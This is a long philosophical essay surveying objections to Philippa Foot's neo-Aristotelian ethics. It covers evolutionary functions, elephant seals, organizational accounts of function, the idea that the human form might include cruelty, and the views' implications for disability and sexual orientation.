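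Foot would reply with Quinn's argument, but it starts from the judgment that certain actions are shameful, which Callicles doesn't accept. At the start of *Rationality and Goodness*, she sets aside Callicles and others who deny that justice is a virtue. She says she is writing for a "moral doubter", who agrees that justice is a virtue but worries that it may be irrational to act justly in a difficult situation.

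Foot does answer the doubter, whose worry came from a theory of rationality, by giving her good grounds for being more confident that the farm boy chose well than that the theory is true. Foot doesn't have to make Callicles care, and it's doubtful that any philosopher could, but she still owes an answer to another question about him. Internet Infidels' *Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism* (2026), which treats moral rules as advice for anyone who wants people to thrive, concedes that there isn't much to say to Dostoevsky's Underground Man if he truly scorns happiness, including his own. Foot can at least say that such a man is reasoning badly, even if he doesn't listen.

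But to say this of Callicles, Foot has to show that justice is part of reasoning well for a human being, and Quinn's argument can't show that. If human beings turned out to be creatures that cooperate when others are watching and cheat when it benefits them, Callicles might be reasoning well by Foot's own standard. He might even claim to be human by ancestry but not in form.

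## Does evolutionary biology undermine natural goodness?

Evolutionary biology seems an obvious way to find out whether human beings are creatures that cheat whenever it benefits them. Many critics think it also undermines Foot's whole approach, because she took her picture of living things from Aristotle, who knew nothing of natural selection. They make two objections that are easily confused. One is that species have no essences, so there is no human nature on which to base ethics. The other is that a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for, which may not benefit the creature.

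### Do species need essences?

Gold is the standard example of a kind with an essence. Every gold atom has 79 protons, nothing else does, and this explains how gold behaves. If species were kinds of this sort, all tigers and only tigers would share some property that made them what they are.

According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, Aristotle held that each species has a natural state, and that its members depart from it only when something interferes. But the same genes produce different bodies in different environments, and population genetics gives no basis for calling one of these bodies the normal one. David Hull concluded that *Homo sapiens* has no inner essence, because evolution could remove any inner property from a species without creating a new species. Philip Kitcher added that even if our species had an essence, it wouldn't be rationality, since our descendants could evolve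 to have very little of it.

Jay Odenbaugh rejects Foot's view for other reasons, but he defends it against this objection. In *Nothing in Ethics Makes Sense Except in the Light of Evolution?*, Odenbaugh (2014) argues that the essence Hull and Kitcher have in mind is too much like gold's. He prefers Richard Boyd's idea that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, either because some cause others or because they have a common cause. An individual can lack some of the properties, and the cluster can change over time, so essences of this modest sort are consistent with evolutionary biology.

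Foot and Thompson probably don't need even Boyd's clusters, because these depend on what usually occurs together and natural-historical judgments don't. Thompson's comparison with language gives a better answer to Kitcher. Our dim descendants could belong to our species without sharing our life form, as a community can survive while its language turns into another. There would be no exact moment when the human form ended, just as there was none when people in Gaul switched from Latin to French.

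Bacteria give another reason not to equate life forms with species. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a population whose members interbreed. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so they belong to no species on this definition, but they do have ways of living.

### Fighting for a harem

The objection about functions is harder to answer. Land (2019) points out in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot* that Foot's account relies on functions to distinguish the traits that matter from those that don't. If biologists have shown that functions have nothing to do with a creature's good, she can't use them this way.

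William FitzPatrick developed this objection in his book *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000). He starts from the view, associated with Richard Dawkins, that natural selection occurs when genes affect organisms in ways that lead to more copies of those genes. FitzPatrick concludes that the ultimate end of an organism's parts and behaviour is to replicate its genes. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it does, other than by accident, to promote that end.

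FitzPatrick's best-known example is the elephant seal. Males fight for exclusive control of a harem, and females mate only with the dominant male. Males that fight tend to have more offspring than males that don't, so the genes behind the fighting have spread. But the fights often injure the seals and sometimes kill them. According to Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, FitzPatrick takes this to show that a trait can have a biological function without promoting the animal's welfare in any plausible sense.

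In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, FitzPatrick argues that a trait's function depends on its history. He thinks that unless we ask which effects helped the trait to spread, we can only distinguish functions from useful accidents arbitrarily. The noise the heart makes may be useful, for example, but the heart's function is to pump blood. He adds that functions might have been a good basis for ethics if a benevolent designer had made living things with human flourishing in view. But when a trait benefits its owner, natural selection favours it only if the benefit also helps to spread genes.

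Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, defends Foot against these arguments. He argues that for elephant seals, as for elk, reproduction is part of flourishing, and fighting is how a bull gets to reproduce. He also argues that FitzPatrick relies on our ordinary idea of how well an animal is doing, which isn't what Foot means by flourishing.

Lott also thinks we can recognise useful accidents without looking at evolutionary history. Suppose a hunter spares a tiger because the pattern of fur on its face reminds him of his mother. The pattern has saved the tiger's life, but it has no function, because tigers don't characteristically have such faces or survive because of them. A tiger's speed does have a function, because tigers live by catching prey.

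On Lott's view, Foot and the evolutionary biologist are answering different questions. The biologist explains how elephant seals came to fight, which requires knowing which genes spread and why. Foot's kind of question is what fighting does in the life of an elephant seal, and the answer is that it wins a bull his mates. Both answers can be true, much as a historian can explain how a law was passed while a lawyer explains what it now requires.

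The seals are therefore a poor counterexample to Foot. Moosavi thinks FitzPatrick has a better one in ant colonies, where the queen and her sterile daughters, the workers, compete over the ratio of males to females the colony raises. In many species, a worker shares more genes with her sisters than with her brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so the ratio that best spreads the workers' genes differs from the one that best spreads the queen's. This contest has an evolutionary function though it doesn't increase the number of offspring that any ant or the colony produces. Foot would probably have to say that it has no function in her sense, and that a worker who took no part in it wouldn't be defective.

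Lott can accept this, since he thinks that there are two notions of function. But then we need to know whether Foot's notion tells us anything about ants or only about how people talk about them. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, presses this point although she is sympathetic to Foot. She reconstructs Foot's case for naturalism roughly like this:

1. Natural goodness in plants and other animals is part of nature.
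2. If so, natural goodness in human beings is also part of nature.
3. Moral goodness is natural goodness in human beings.
4. So moral goodness is part of nature.

If Foot defined natural goodness in terms of gene replication, few people would doubt that plants and animals have it. But the standard for seals would then have little in common with the standard for people, and her extension of natural goodness to human ethics would fail. Because she defines it in terms of flourishing, that extension is plausible, but she has to defend the claim that plants and animals have natural goodness at all. If biologists can explain everything about oaks without referring to flourishing, there may be no such thing as an oak's flourishing.

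### Odenbaugh's dilemma

Odenbaugh doubts that anyone can defend that first step without giving up on ethics as we know it. He argues that if Foot adopts selected-effects functions, her view is naturalistic but counts traits we know to be bad as good, and that if she adopts any other account of functions that could support moral judgments, her view is no longer naturalistic.

Odenbaugh favours selected-effects functions because they explain how something can be supposed to do what it has never done. A baby's defective heart is supposed to pump blood properly because natural selection favoured past hearts for doing so. But the same reasoning applies to behaviour. Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer have suggested that natural selection favoured rape by men who couldn't otherwise find mates. If they were right, such a man who didn't commit rape would be malfunctioning. Odenbaugh thinks Thornhill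 and Palmer are wrong, partly because they have no evidence that the behaviour varies heritably in the way their hypothesis requires. But he also thinks the wrongness of rape shouldn't depend on how that research turns out.

He then considers an amendment that might help Foot. According to the theory of gene-culture coevolution, people inherit customs and skills as well as genes, and selection acts on both. In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's expedition got stuck in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. His carefully chosen crew had supplies for three years, but they all died. The Inuit could live in the same region because they had learned from earlier generations how to build snow houses, burn seal fat in stone lamps and hunt seals through holes in the ice. Customs can also affect which genes spread. In dairy-farming regions, up to 90% of adults can digest the sugar in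 milk, while elsewhere the figure is typically less than 20%.

On the amended account, the function of a custom is the effect for which cultural selection favoured it. This seems to help Foot. People may have kept up the practice of promising because groups that had it could cooperate better. If so, its cultural function would be close to the purpose Anscombe attributed to it.

Odenbaugh's objection is based on a different custom, altruistic punishment, in which people give up something of their own to punish somebody. In an experiment called the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In many cultures, people refuse offers that seem unfair, giving up money to punish the proposer. This is puzzling because people who never punish anyone would seem to do better.

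The anthropologist Robert Boyd and his colleagues simulated how altruistic punishment might spread. They began with one group of punishers and 127 groups of defectors, who benefit from cooperation without contributing. Within a group, defectors do best and punishers do worst, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. But groups with fewer defectors tend to win conflicts with other groups. Over 2,000 time periods, punishment kept cooperation common even in fairly large groups.

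Odenbaugh infers that altruistic punishment has the function of helping to drive less cooperative groups to extinction. He also describes a real conflict between the Nuer and the Dinka, though it did not necessarily involve punishment. The two groups lived in the same marshes in southern Sudan and had the same technology, but their customs about cattle, kinship and marriage differed. As a result, the Nuer often outnumbered the Dinka two to one in raids. Between 1820 and 1860, they took over Dinka territory and killed or absorbed its inhabitants. On the amended account, Nuer who had left their neighbours alone would have been as defective as Foot's free-riding wolf. Under the amendment, ethics no longer reduces to biology, but the account still implies that a kind of xenophobia is good.

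Odenbaugh draws his conclusion about punishment too quickly. Whenever selection favours a trait, the trait replaces its rivals, but we don't say that the heart's function is to drive animals with worse hearts to extinction. Its function is to pump blood, because that effect gave it the advantage. Similarly, altruistic punishment spread in the simulation because it made people cooperate, so we could say that its function is to secure cooperation. But this reply doesn't work for every custom. If a custom of raiding spread because raiders took their neighbours' land, then taking land is its selected-effects function, and Odenbaugh needs only one such example.

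Foot wouldn't be troubled by this objection, because she never accepted selected-effects functions. Odenbaugh calls philosophers who defend her on this ground "new vitalists", after the old theory that living things contain a special life force. The label is unfair, since someone can say that roots nourish an oak without adding a force to the chemistry. His better point is that functions may not exist even if biologists have to think in terms of them. Similarly, we might have to treat people as having beliefs to predict what they will do, but beliefs could still be only a useful fiction. Lewens makes a similar argument about life forms.

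### Three accounts of the heart

Philosophers of biology have proposed several accounts of function, and FitzPatrick and Odenbaugh both reject the alternatives to the account based on selection. The heart is a convenient example for comparing these accounts.

| Account | Why the heart's function is to pump blood | When a heart malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Pumping contributes to something that the body can do, such as supplying its muscles with oxygen. | When it doesn't do what other hearts do |
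| Selected-effects | Past hearts pumped blood, and selection favoured them for it. | When it doesn't do what selection favoured past hearts for doing |
| Organizational | Pumping helps to keep the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. | When it contributes to the body's upkeep poorly or not at all |

Causal-role accounts, which derive from the philosopher Robert Cummins, are the most permissive. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that a beating heart pumps blood but also produces pressure waves. If we wanted to explain how a nurse can feel a patient's pulse, the waves would have a causal-role function too. They have no selected-effects function, because selection didn't favour hearts for producing them.

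Causal-role accounts also make it hard to say that anything has failed. If a heart no longer pumps blood, it contributes nothing to circulation, so it seems to have no function it could fail to perform. A defender can compare it with other hearts, as in the table. But then the standard depends on what most hearts do, and Foot denies that the majority sets the standard.

Selected-effects accounts deal with failure much better, but they make the heart's present effects irrelevant to its function. Evolutionary biologists may accept that, but physiologists and neuroscientists usually want to know what a part does now, as Harvey did when he studied the heart two centuries before Darwin.

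Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions by their present effects, but they don't count every effect as a function. The heart circulates blood, which brings nutrients to the body's cells, including the heart's own, and removes their waste. By beating, the heart therefore helps to maintain itself. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin argues that this self-maintenance can explain why a particular heart still exists, whereas natural selection can explain only why there are hearts of that type.

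A candle flame also maintains itself, since its heat melts the wax it burns. Mossio and colleagues therefore require a self-maintaining system to have distinct parts that contribute in different ways, which a flame lacks. Reproduction is another problem for the account, because a rabbit can stay alive without reproducing. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, extend the account to functions that cross generations. The debate between organizational and selection-based accounts is still open. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, which defends the organizational approach, says it remains contentious whether selection-based accounts explain purpose in nature or reduce it to a by-product of evolution.

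### Staying alive and living well

Moosavi thinks Foot needs the organizational account. She claims only that biologists need it for part of their work, not that it should replace the other accounts. She argues that it works only if we add something very like Foot's idea of flourishing.

She begins with an objection from the philosopher Justin Garson. After a panic attack, people may worry about having another and monitor their heartbeat, taking every flutter for a sign of disaster. They may also avoid the place where the attack happened, so they never learn that it was safe. These habits help bring on more attacks, so the disorder seems to meet Mossio and colleagues' conditions for a self-maintaining system. But nobody thinks that the vigilance has the function of maintaining the disorder, which doctors regard as a dysfunction.

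Moosavi thinks the habits lack a function because no good comes of them. Following McLaughlin, she concludes that only something with a welfare of its own can have parts with organizational functions. A panic disorder, unlike the woman who has it, can't be better or worse off.

An organism's welfare must be more than its continued existence. A heart that beats irregularly is malfunctioning even if it keeps its owner alive for years, so there must be a difference between staying alive and staying alive well. Saborido and Moreno tried to explain that difference without mentioning welfare, by proposing that a malfunction narrows the range of conditions in which an organism can survive. Moosavi answers that we would first need to know how wide the range should be, since a healthy person can't breathe under water and a healthy sloth can't run like a deer. We also can't use the organism's own earlier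 range as a benchmark, because it may have been malfunctioning since birth.

Moosavi's best example is Laron syndrome, an inherited condition in which the body doesn't respond to growth hormone. People with the syndrome are very short, tend to be obese, and are prone to some neurological and metabolic problems. But studies suggest that they live as long as other people and are much less likely to get cancer or type 2 diabetes, because their insensitivity to the hormone protects them. Doctors still classify their hormone receptors as malfunctioning, though the receptors might be working better than other people's if functioning well meant only helping a person survive. Moosavi explains this by saying that growth is also part of how human beings flourish, so a way of staying alive that prevents growth isn't a good one for us.

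The example shows that survival is not enough, but not that biologists need the idea of flourishing. A selected-effects account also implies that the receptors malfunction in people with Laron syndrome, because selection presumably favoured them for responding to growth hormone and in these people they don't. So a biologist could use the organizational account to describe what a part does now and the selected-effects account to determine when it has failed. To rule out this combination, Moosavi would need cases in which biologists identify a malfunction without relying on evolutionary history. Physiology between Harvey and Darwin is a good place to look, since physiologists could already tell a healthy heart from a diseased one.

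Even if Moosavi is right, organizational functions concern how an organism maintains itself, which is only one of the goods that Foot and Hursthouse recognise in plants and animals. Human flourishing includes acting for good reasons, and Moosavi agrees with Lott that we can't learn from biology what those reasons are. So she doesn't expect biologists to discover which traits are virtues.

Moosavi also denies that biologists need to study ethics before they can study kidneys, because a physiologist needs only a rough idea of the rest of human life. Psychology is different. If lacking empathy helps psychopaths survive, but people can't develop morally without empathy, Moosavi says the lack would not count as functioning well, and researchers who study such disorders should pay attention to what philosophers say about moral development. Similarly, she says that violence and deception would have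 no proper function unless they contributed to human welfare, even if they helped people survive.

This verdict wouldn't help against Callicles, who thinks that deceiving weaker people can be part of living well. The organizational account can't show that he is wrong until someone shows that human welfare requires honesty. Moosavi accepts that her argument doesn't support any particular list of virtues. It is meant to show that biologists evaluate oaks and owls the way Foot evaluates people, and the content of the human standard still has to be settled separately.

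### Does biology need organisms?

Lott and John Hacker-Wright answer the critics more directly, arguing that evolutionary biology already depends on the concept of a life form. Lott writes that "to so much as have a topic for evolutionary explanation", we must rely on judgments about life forms. We can't ask why bobcats came to breed in spring unless we already know that they do.

Moosavi thinks this argument is too quick, because a science can start with an idea and later do without it. Her example is organic chemistry. Chemists originally defined the subject as the study of compounds found in living things, which many of them thought contained a vital force. When they found that they could obtain the same compounds from non-living sources, they redefined it as the study of certain carbon compounds. Organic chemists today don't need to distinguish living things from anything else.

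In *Is the Neo-Aristotelian Concept of Organism Presupposed in Biology?*, Moosavi argues that something similar happened in evolutionary biology. Darwin wanted to explain how organisms change and why they suit their surroundings. In the twentieth century, biologists combined his theory with genetics in the Modern Synthesis. In 1937, Theodosius Dobzhansky defined evolution as "a change in the genetic composition of populations". On this definition, a herd of zebras evolves when the genes of faster zebras become more common in it, and the zebras are only intermediaries between their genes and the environment.

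Moosavi is right that the definition doesn't mention organisms, but biologists do mention them when they explain a particular change. Genes for speed spread among zebras because fast zebras escape from predators. According to a standard textbook that she discusses, weaver ants use silk from their larvae to bind leaves into nests because genetic variations behind this behaviour improved the ants' survival and reproduction. If Thompson is right that we can't recognise reproduction without some idea of a life form, this explanation relies on such an idea. Lott's argument is therefore stronger than Moosavi allows. But it isn't enough to establish natural goodness, because a biologist can count how many zebras survive without calling the slow ones defective.

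Moosavi finds more support for Foot in evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how the development of individual organisms affects evolution. The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard argues that new traits often begin when a developing organism adjusts to a mutation or a change in its environment. Genes that suit the new trait may spread only later. In experiments published in the 1950s, C. H. Waddington exposed developing fruit flies to stress, and some developed an abnormal form. He bred from those flies, and after several generations their descendants developed the abnormal form without any stress, so the form had appeared before the genes that suit it had spread.

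If West-Eberhard is right, we can't explain evolution without referring to what whole organisms do. But biologists disagree about how much this matters. In 2014, *Nature* published an exchange on whether evolutionary theory needs a rethink. One side answered "Yes, urgently" and the other "No, all is well". Sceptics pointed out that researchers had documented few cases like Waddington's outside the laboratory.

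For this reason, Moosavi thinks neo-Aristotelians should look to developmental biology itself. Researchers in that field increasingly accept that they need to consider the whole organism to explain how an embryo grows, and that the embryo doesn't simply carry out instructions in its genes. She admits that this isn't enough, because a biologist can believe that whole organisms regulate their own growth without believing that each kind has a characteristic way of flourishing.

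Lockhart and Lott examined an article on pigs' blood cells that may be better evidence than anything in evolutionary theory. They found it by reading biologists' work, as Moosavi asks neo-Aristotelians to do.

### One goat's own standard

The goat without usable forelegs was a real animal. The morphologist E. J. Slijper described it in 1942, and West-Eberhard uses it to illustrate how organisms adjust. It had large hind legs, a curved spine and an unusually thick neck, and it died in an accident after a year. Moosavi, who names it Hopper, wants to judge it by a standard of its own rather than by how goats live.

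We can't deal with Hopper by saying that goats have *at least* two legs, because then an ordinary goat that lost two legs would have no defect. We also can't invent a sub-kind of two-legged goats whose only member is Hopper.

Moosavi's own account draws on the philosopher Denis Walsh's view of what it is to do something for a purpose. Suppose two people buy sweet lemons at a market. One happens to notice the lemons as he walks past, while the other has come to buy them. If the shopkeeper had put the lemons at the back of the shop, only the second shopper would have found them. If another shop had sold them instead, she would have gone there. Walsh thinks we can explain her trip by its goal because she would have adjusted what she did to reach it.

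Bodies adjust in a similar way without having intentions. On Moosavi's account, a feature is naturally good in an individual organism if it meets two conditions:

- If the organism had the feature, the feature would serve another of the organism's goods, and some other good in the organism would serve the feature.
- We can explain these connections without referring to what is good for anyone else.

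A tiger's night vision is good because it helps the tiger hunt in a wide range of circumstances and other parts of the tiger, such as a reflective layer behind the retina, contribute to it. The tiger with a face like the hunter's mother was merely lucky. Wings wouldn't be a good feature in a tiger, however useful, because nothing else in its body is organised for flight. A car's carburettor fails the second condition because we can't fully explain what it is for without mentioning people who want to travel.

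This account distinguishes between two goats that each have only two legs. Hopper's spine, neck and hind legs help it move on two legs, so they are good features in Hopper. A goat that loses two legs in an accident is defective because its body is still organised for walking on four. The account would also help with the Arctic plant in Brazil, since it implies that the plant and its neighbour are equally good if they would respond to changes in the same way.

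Moosavi doesn't try to define goodness in purely causal terms. A pendulum returns to rest after a push, but there is nothing good about its being at rest. So we have to begin with some idea of what is good for an organism, such as survival, and use her two conditions to work out which of its features are also good.

Her account has an odd consequence, which she mentions in a note. If a tiger lacks every part that contributes specifically to night vision, then night vision isn't a natural good for that tiger, and its inability to see in the dark isn't a defect. A tiger with a damaged reflective layer could therefore have a defect that a tiger with none of the necessary parts doesn't have. In general, the more completely an organism lacks the parts for a capacity, the harder it is to call the missing capacity a defect.

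This would be a serious problem in ethics. An ordinary liar may still feel ashamed and want the trust that his lies destroy, so parts of his character would support honesty if he became honest. But somebody could organise his whole life around deceit and feel no pull towards anything else. Moosavi could say we should assume from the start that honesty is a human good. But her account is supposed to find each individual's standard in facts about that individual, and nothing in this man's character would support honesty. His dishonesty might then not be a defect, even though the ordinary liar's was. Foot avoids this result because she appeals to a shared human form and so judges both men by how human beings live.

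## What if the human form includes cruelty, or counts some people as defective?

Foot judges a deceitful man by how human beings live, but human beings have also lived by war, slavery and favouring their own group at the expense of strangers. If these belong to the human form, Thompson's rule seems to imply that a gentle person is defective. Odenbaugh reached a similar result from selected-effects functions, but Foot can't escape the problem just by rejecting those functions, because domination might play a part in human life now, whatever selection favoured in the past.

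Callicles would say that the human form does include cruelty. Chrisoula Andreou (2006), in *Getting On in a Varied World*, restates his view as the claim that human beings can't get on without hierarchies of power. She finds this no more plausible than Foot's claim that human beings can't get on without justice. She thinks Callicles and Foot both overlook the possibility that there is more than one sound way to be human.

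### Catkins and twigs

Andreou takes an example from the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy. Some moths produce two broods of caterpillars a year. The spring caterpillars eat catkins, the drooping flowers of the oak, and come to look like them. The summer caterpillars eat oak leaves and come to look like twigs. What a caterpillar eats in its first three days determines which form it takes, and neither form is defective.

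Andreou then imagines "shumans", two-legged mammals that grow up just or unjust depending on cues in early life. Shumans couldn't survive without this flexibility, so neither type is defective. Human beings might be similar. Hrdy has suggested that the traits of sociopaths may be a sound response to certain conditions in infancy. Andreou leaves open whether this is true, but argues that Foot can't infer that injustice is a defect from the fact that human beings need justice. Aristotle made the same kind of mistake when he assumed that there was one sound human body and concluded that women were defective men.

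An individual can also be caring in some situations and not in others. A mother bird may bravely drive a predator from her nest and yet do nothing when an older chick attacks the last one to hatch. Research by the ornithologist David Lack suggests that a bird that tries to raise every chick doesn't necessarily raise the most. So Andreou thinks Foot was too quick to call a neglectful lioness defective, and she asks why a sound human being couldn't be just in some situations and unjust in others. Foot can reply that defects may be very common, but she can't simply assume that people who are sometimes unjust are defective.

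Andreou's most disturbing example is parents who neglect or kill infants of one sex. In some conditions, one sex is likely to give a mother far more descendants than the other, so she may leave more by favouring it. Hrdy's book includes a picture of a five-month-old girl dying of malnutrition next to her plump twin brother. Andreou regards such neglect as often immoral but naturally sound, because it makes reproduction more efficient.

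The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Andreou has misread Foot, who never meant that human beings should reason and act in whatever way promotes survival and reproduction. This is right about Foot, who thought people could have good reasons not to have children. If we don't judge a human life by its number of descendants, then having more of them can't show that starving a daughter is sound. But this reply only removes Andreou's reason for calling the neglect sound, and we still need an account of what makes it a defect.

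Scott Woodcock presents this difficulty as a dilemma for Foot. Either her natural norms have morally objectionable results, or she avoids those results by relying on a standard that doesn't come from natural norms. Jessy Jordan replies that Foot's standard indeed isn't based on what is empirically typical, but that this is no weakness. Whether it is a weakness surely depends on how we could find out what the standard requires.

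The moths are consistent with the idea of a shared form, because a natural history can include the statement that the caterpillar grows to resemble its first food, which is true of both broods. But Andreou shows that the human form might also include traits that develop only under certain conditions, and that some of these might be morally ugly.

In a passage that Andreou quotes in a note, Hursthouse argues against the possibility that good human beings take whatever they want and ignore law and morality. They wouldn't bother with children, who would all die of neglect. This is a good reason to deny that complete ruthlessness is sound, but it doesn't show that a man who brings up his children lovingly and robs strangers is defective. Such men are much more common than people who are ruthless towards everyone.

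### How much honesty does a human being need?

In *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, Millum argues that the well-functioning human being would be a mixture of this kind. He begins with the example of a deer, which would run faster if it had longer legs and less fat, but would have smaller reserves of energy. Natural selection tends to produce the speed at which the advantages most outweigh the disadvantages, so a deer can be too fast as well as too slow.

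Millum thinks honesty works the same way. Suppose two people farm together. Each would do best to idle while the other works, but if both idle, both go hungry. A sensible strategy is to cooperate with people who have cooperated before, and to cheat when nobody will find out or when the other person is a stranger one won't meet again. Nobody trusts a person who never keeps promises, so he loses the benefits of cooperation, but a person who always keeps them gets exploited. So a well-functioning human being would be partly virtuous and partly vicious.

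If moral goodness were good functioning in this sense, we could criticise people for being kind to strangers or for failing to take advantage of the vulnerable. Millum finds that absurd, and concludes that calling someone morally good doesn't mean the same sort of thing as calling them healthy.

Millum uses an evolutionary notion of function that Foot rejects, though he thinks any plausible notion that allows her claims about organisms would give the same result. That seems doubtful. His calculation finds the degree of honesty that best serves an individual's own genes, and by that measure the wolf that eats without hunting may be doing very well. Anscombe's argument was about what people need from one another. They need promises most when fear and affection aren't enough to make others do what they need, and those are the situations in which Millum's well-functioning human being would cheat.

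Foot also never equated virtue with keeping every promise, since she thought a trivial promise could give way to something more important. So Millum's scale, which puts unconditional cooperation at the virtuous end, doesn't quite measure what she meant by virtue.

Still, given the example of the elk, it is fair to ask how far a virtue has to extend. People in a town that lives by plundering its neighbours may be honest with one another. To condemn them, Foot needs to show that human beings don't live well at one another's expense the way elk do.

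### Jellyfish on the rocks

In a note to *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson replies to critics who think history shows that justice does not belong to human practical reason. He compares human history with that of the umbrella jelly, a kind of jellyfish. A biologist's monograph describes how it develops from egg to adult, although nearly all umbrella jellies starve, hit rocks or get eaten first. Nobody would call the biologist too optimistic, and Thompson says that "the bloody course of human history" does even less to refute the claim about justice.

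He is right that we can't refute this claim by counting massacres. But Callicles could likewise say that domination belongs to human life, and that the millions who live peacefully are like jellyfish that never grew up. If the reply works for both claims, it can't help us choose between them.

In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson accepts something close to this. He separates three claims that he thinks Foot's readers confuse:

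- There could be a life form whose members reason well by acting on considerations other than how to get what they want.
- Human beings have such a form.
- The considerations on which a sound human being acts include those of justice, benevolence and prudence.

According to Thompson, Callicles could accept everything except the last claim. The reply about the jellyfish therefore answers one bad objection to Foot's view, but she still has to support the view in some other way. Thompson doesn't think a close study of human life could provide that support, because he thinks we know the place of justice in human life from the inside.

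The comparison with jellyfish also has a weakness, because hitting a rock happens to a jellyfish, whereas people carry out massacres, often with careful planning. Natural histories describe what creatures do, so organised violence is a stronger candidate for the human one than starvation is for the jellyfish's. Thompson could answer that bodies also produce tumours. But doctors can show how a tumour interferes with the organs around it, and a defender of Foot would have to show how cruelty interferes with human life.

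To some extent she can. Every adult, however cruel, survived childhood only because somebody fed and protected them. People can grow up, make friends and work together without anyone torturing them. This is good evidence that care has a place in human life that cruelty doesn't have. We can learn less from it about aggression, which people also use to protect those they care for, or about hierarchy, since children need adults with some authority over them. We also can't infer from it how a town should treat its neighbours.

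Lewens would say that biology can't help us any further. He thinks the only biologically respectable notion of human nature covers whatever dispositions are reliably found in the species as a whole. Kindness and cruelty would presumably both qualify, so we couldn't use this notion to decide which to encourage.

### Childless people and gay people

Foot's theory might also condemn people who have done nothing wrong. Since plants and animals are defective if they can't reproduce, a critic may expect her to say that everyone without children falls short as a human being. Foot tries to avoid this by distinguishing being unable to have children from choosing not to. She counts the inability as a defect, but one that is bad luck and doesn't reflect on the person's will. Choosing not to have children needn't be a defect, and a virtue such as justice may even require it.

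Sexual orientation doesn't fit this distinction neatly. A gay man may be able to father children, and he didn't choose whom to desire. The problem looks worse for Hursthouse, who includes the continuance of the species among her four ends. In *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism*, a reply to the philosopher Brad Hooker, Hursthouse (2002) denies that she has to call homosexuality a vice. Her test applies to character traits, which must serve the four ends or at least not work against them. Homosexuality isn't a character trait, so it can't be a virtue or a vice. She says the same about vegetarianism, though she adds that compassion may require people to practise it.

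This answers the charge about vice, but Hursthouse's scheme also evaluates desires. A critic could ask whether a sexual desire that doesn't lead to reproduction is defective, as a wolf's lack of attachment to its pack would be. A possible reply is that worker bees generally leave reproduction to the queen and aren't defective, because that is how their species continues. Human beings can likewise continue as a species without everyone wanting the kind of sex that produces children. Foot also counts friendships and family ties among the things human beings need, and gay people's relationships provide these as well as anyone else's.

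Shane Glackin, in *Three Aristotelian Accounts of Disease and Disability*, borrows an example from Rachel Cooper about a gay man who regrets having no children. Changes in adoption law could solve his problem without changing anything about him. Glackin also gives reasons to distrust confident judgments about who is defective. The World Health Organization classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1990, and some nineteenth-century psychiatrists diagnosed "drapetomania" in enslaved people who ran away. These errors show how easily people can mistake the arrangements of their own society for the human form, but they don't refute Foot, since people can be wrong about real standards.

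### Disability and "a different sort of human being"

Disability is harder for Foot, because defects of sight and hearing are among her standard examples. Glackin argues that a condition is bad for someone only in certain surroundings. Ray Aldred, a philosopher with muscular dystrophy, went to Las Vegas with friends who had to walk long distances in the heat. He turned up the speed of his wheelchair and arrived in better shape than they did.

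Deaf communities have their own languages and literatures, and many of their members see themselves as a linguistic minority. As Glackin describes their view, a Deaf person is no more a deficient human being than a French-speaking Quebecker is a deficient Canadian. Foot worried about a sceptic who asks why he should care about being a good human being. Glackin thinks she should worry more about someone who asks "What if I want to be a different sort of human being?"

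Glackin illustrates the question with Tanner Sack, a convict in China Miéville's novel *The Scar*. The authorities in Tanner's city punish him by having two tentacles implanted in his chest. He later reaches a floating city that accepts him as a free citizen. The tentacles help him do underwater repairs there, and he pays for gills and webbed fingers too. Glackin says Tanner no longer has any good reason to judge his body by the form of life typical of his species.

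That may be true of his body, but Tanner values his new life because he has work, a home and people who treat him with respect. Foot would say that these are the things human beings need. The story is better evidence that people with unusual bodies can meet human needs than that Tanner no longer has them.

Alvarez (2023), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism Has a Disability Problem*, raises an objection about reasons for action. It goes roughly like this:

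1. On Foot's view, people have reason to act for the sake of what human flourishing requires.
2. On her view, human flourishing requires certain physical capacities.
3. So people have reason to act because flourishing requires those capacities.
4. But human beings can flourish without some of those capacities.
5. So Foot's view implies that people have reasons that they don't really have.

For example, it might imply that a contented Deaf woman has a reason to get her hearing restored. Alvarez supports the fourth step with the "mere-difference" view that a physical disability doesn't by itself make anyone worse off. Alvarez also suggests that neo-Aristotelians should give up natural-historical judgments.

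Foot has a less drastic option, because she distinguishes having a defect from being badly off. A slow deer in a zoo is defective, although its slowness does it no harm. So Foot could say that an ear that can't hear is defective as an ear and still agree that a deaf person lacks nothing they need. She thinks human beings need to be able to learn a language, but people can learn a signed one without hearing. She would have to give up the idea that flourishing requires every capacity in the human natural history, but it's hard to see why she would need it.

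Even so, many Deaf people would resent the word "defective". Martha Nussbaum, whose Aristotelianism is more political than Foot's, defends a single standard because she thinks it protects disabled people. She lists capabilities that a society should secure for everyone, including bodily health, affiliation and play. She warns that a different list for people with impairments could let governments avoid paying for what those people need. She also doubts that people's satisfaction always shows how well they are doing, because people often adapt to deprivation. According to Amartya Sen, people in Kerala, who had the highest life expectancy in India, complained of ill health far more often than people in Bihar, who had the lowest.

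Glackin replies that a single standard makes disabled people into inferior instances of one type, much as Aristotle made women into inferior men. Nussbaum says that Aristotle misjudged what women could do. But Glackin points out that this defence works only because women have the relevant capacities, whereas some disabled people lack capacities on the list. He would rather let doctors, society and the people concerned negotiate the standards. He also cites Elizabeth Barnes's point that if we may dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as mere adaptation, we could dismiss gay people's satisfaction in the same way.

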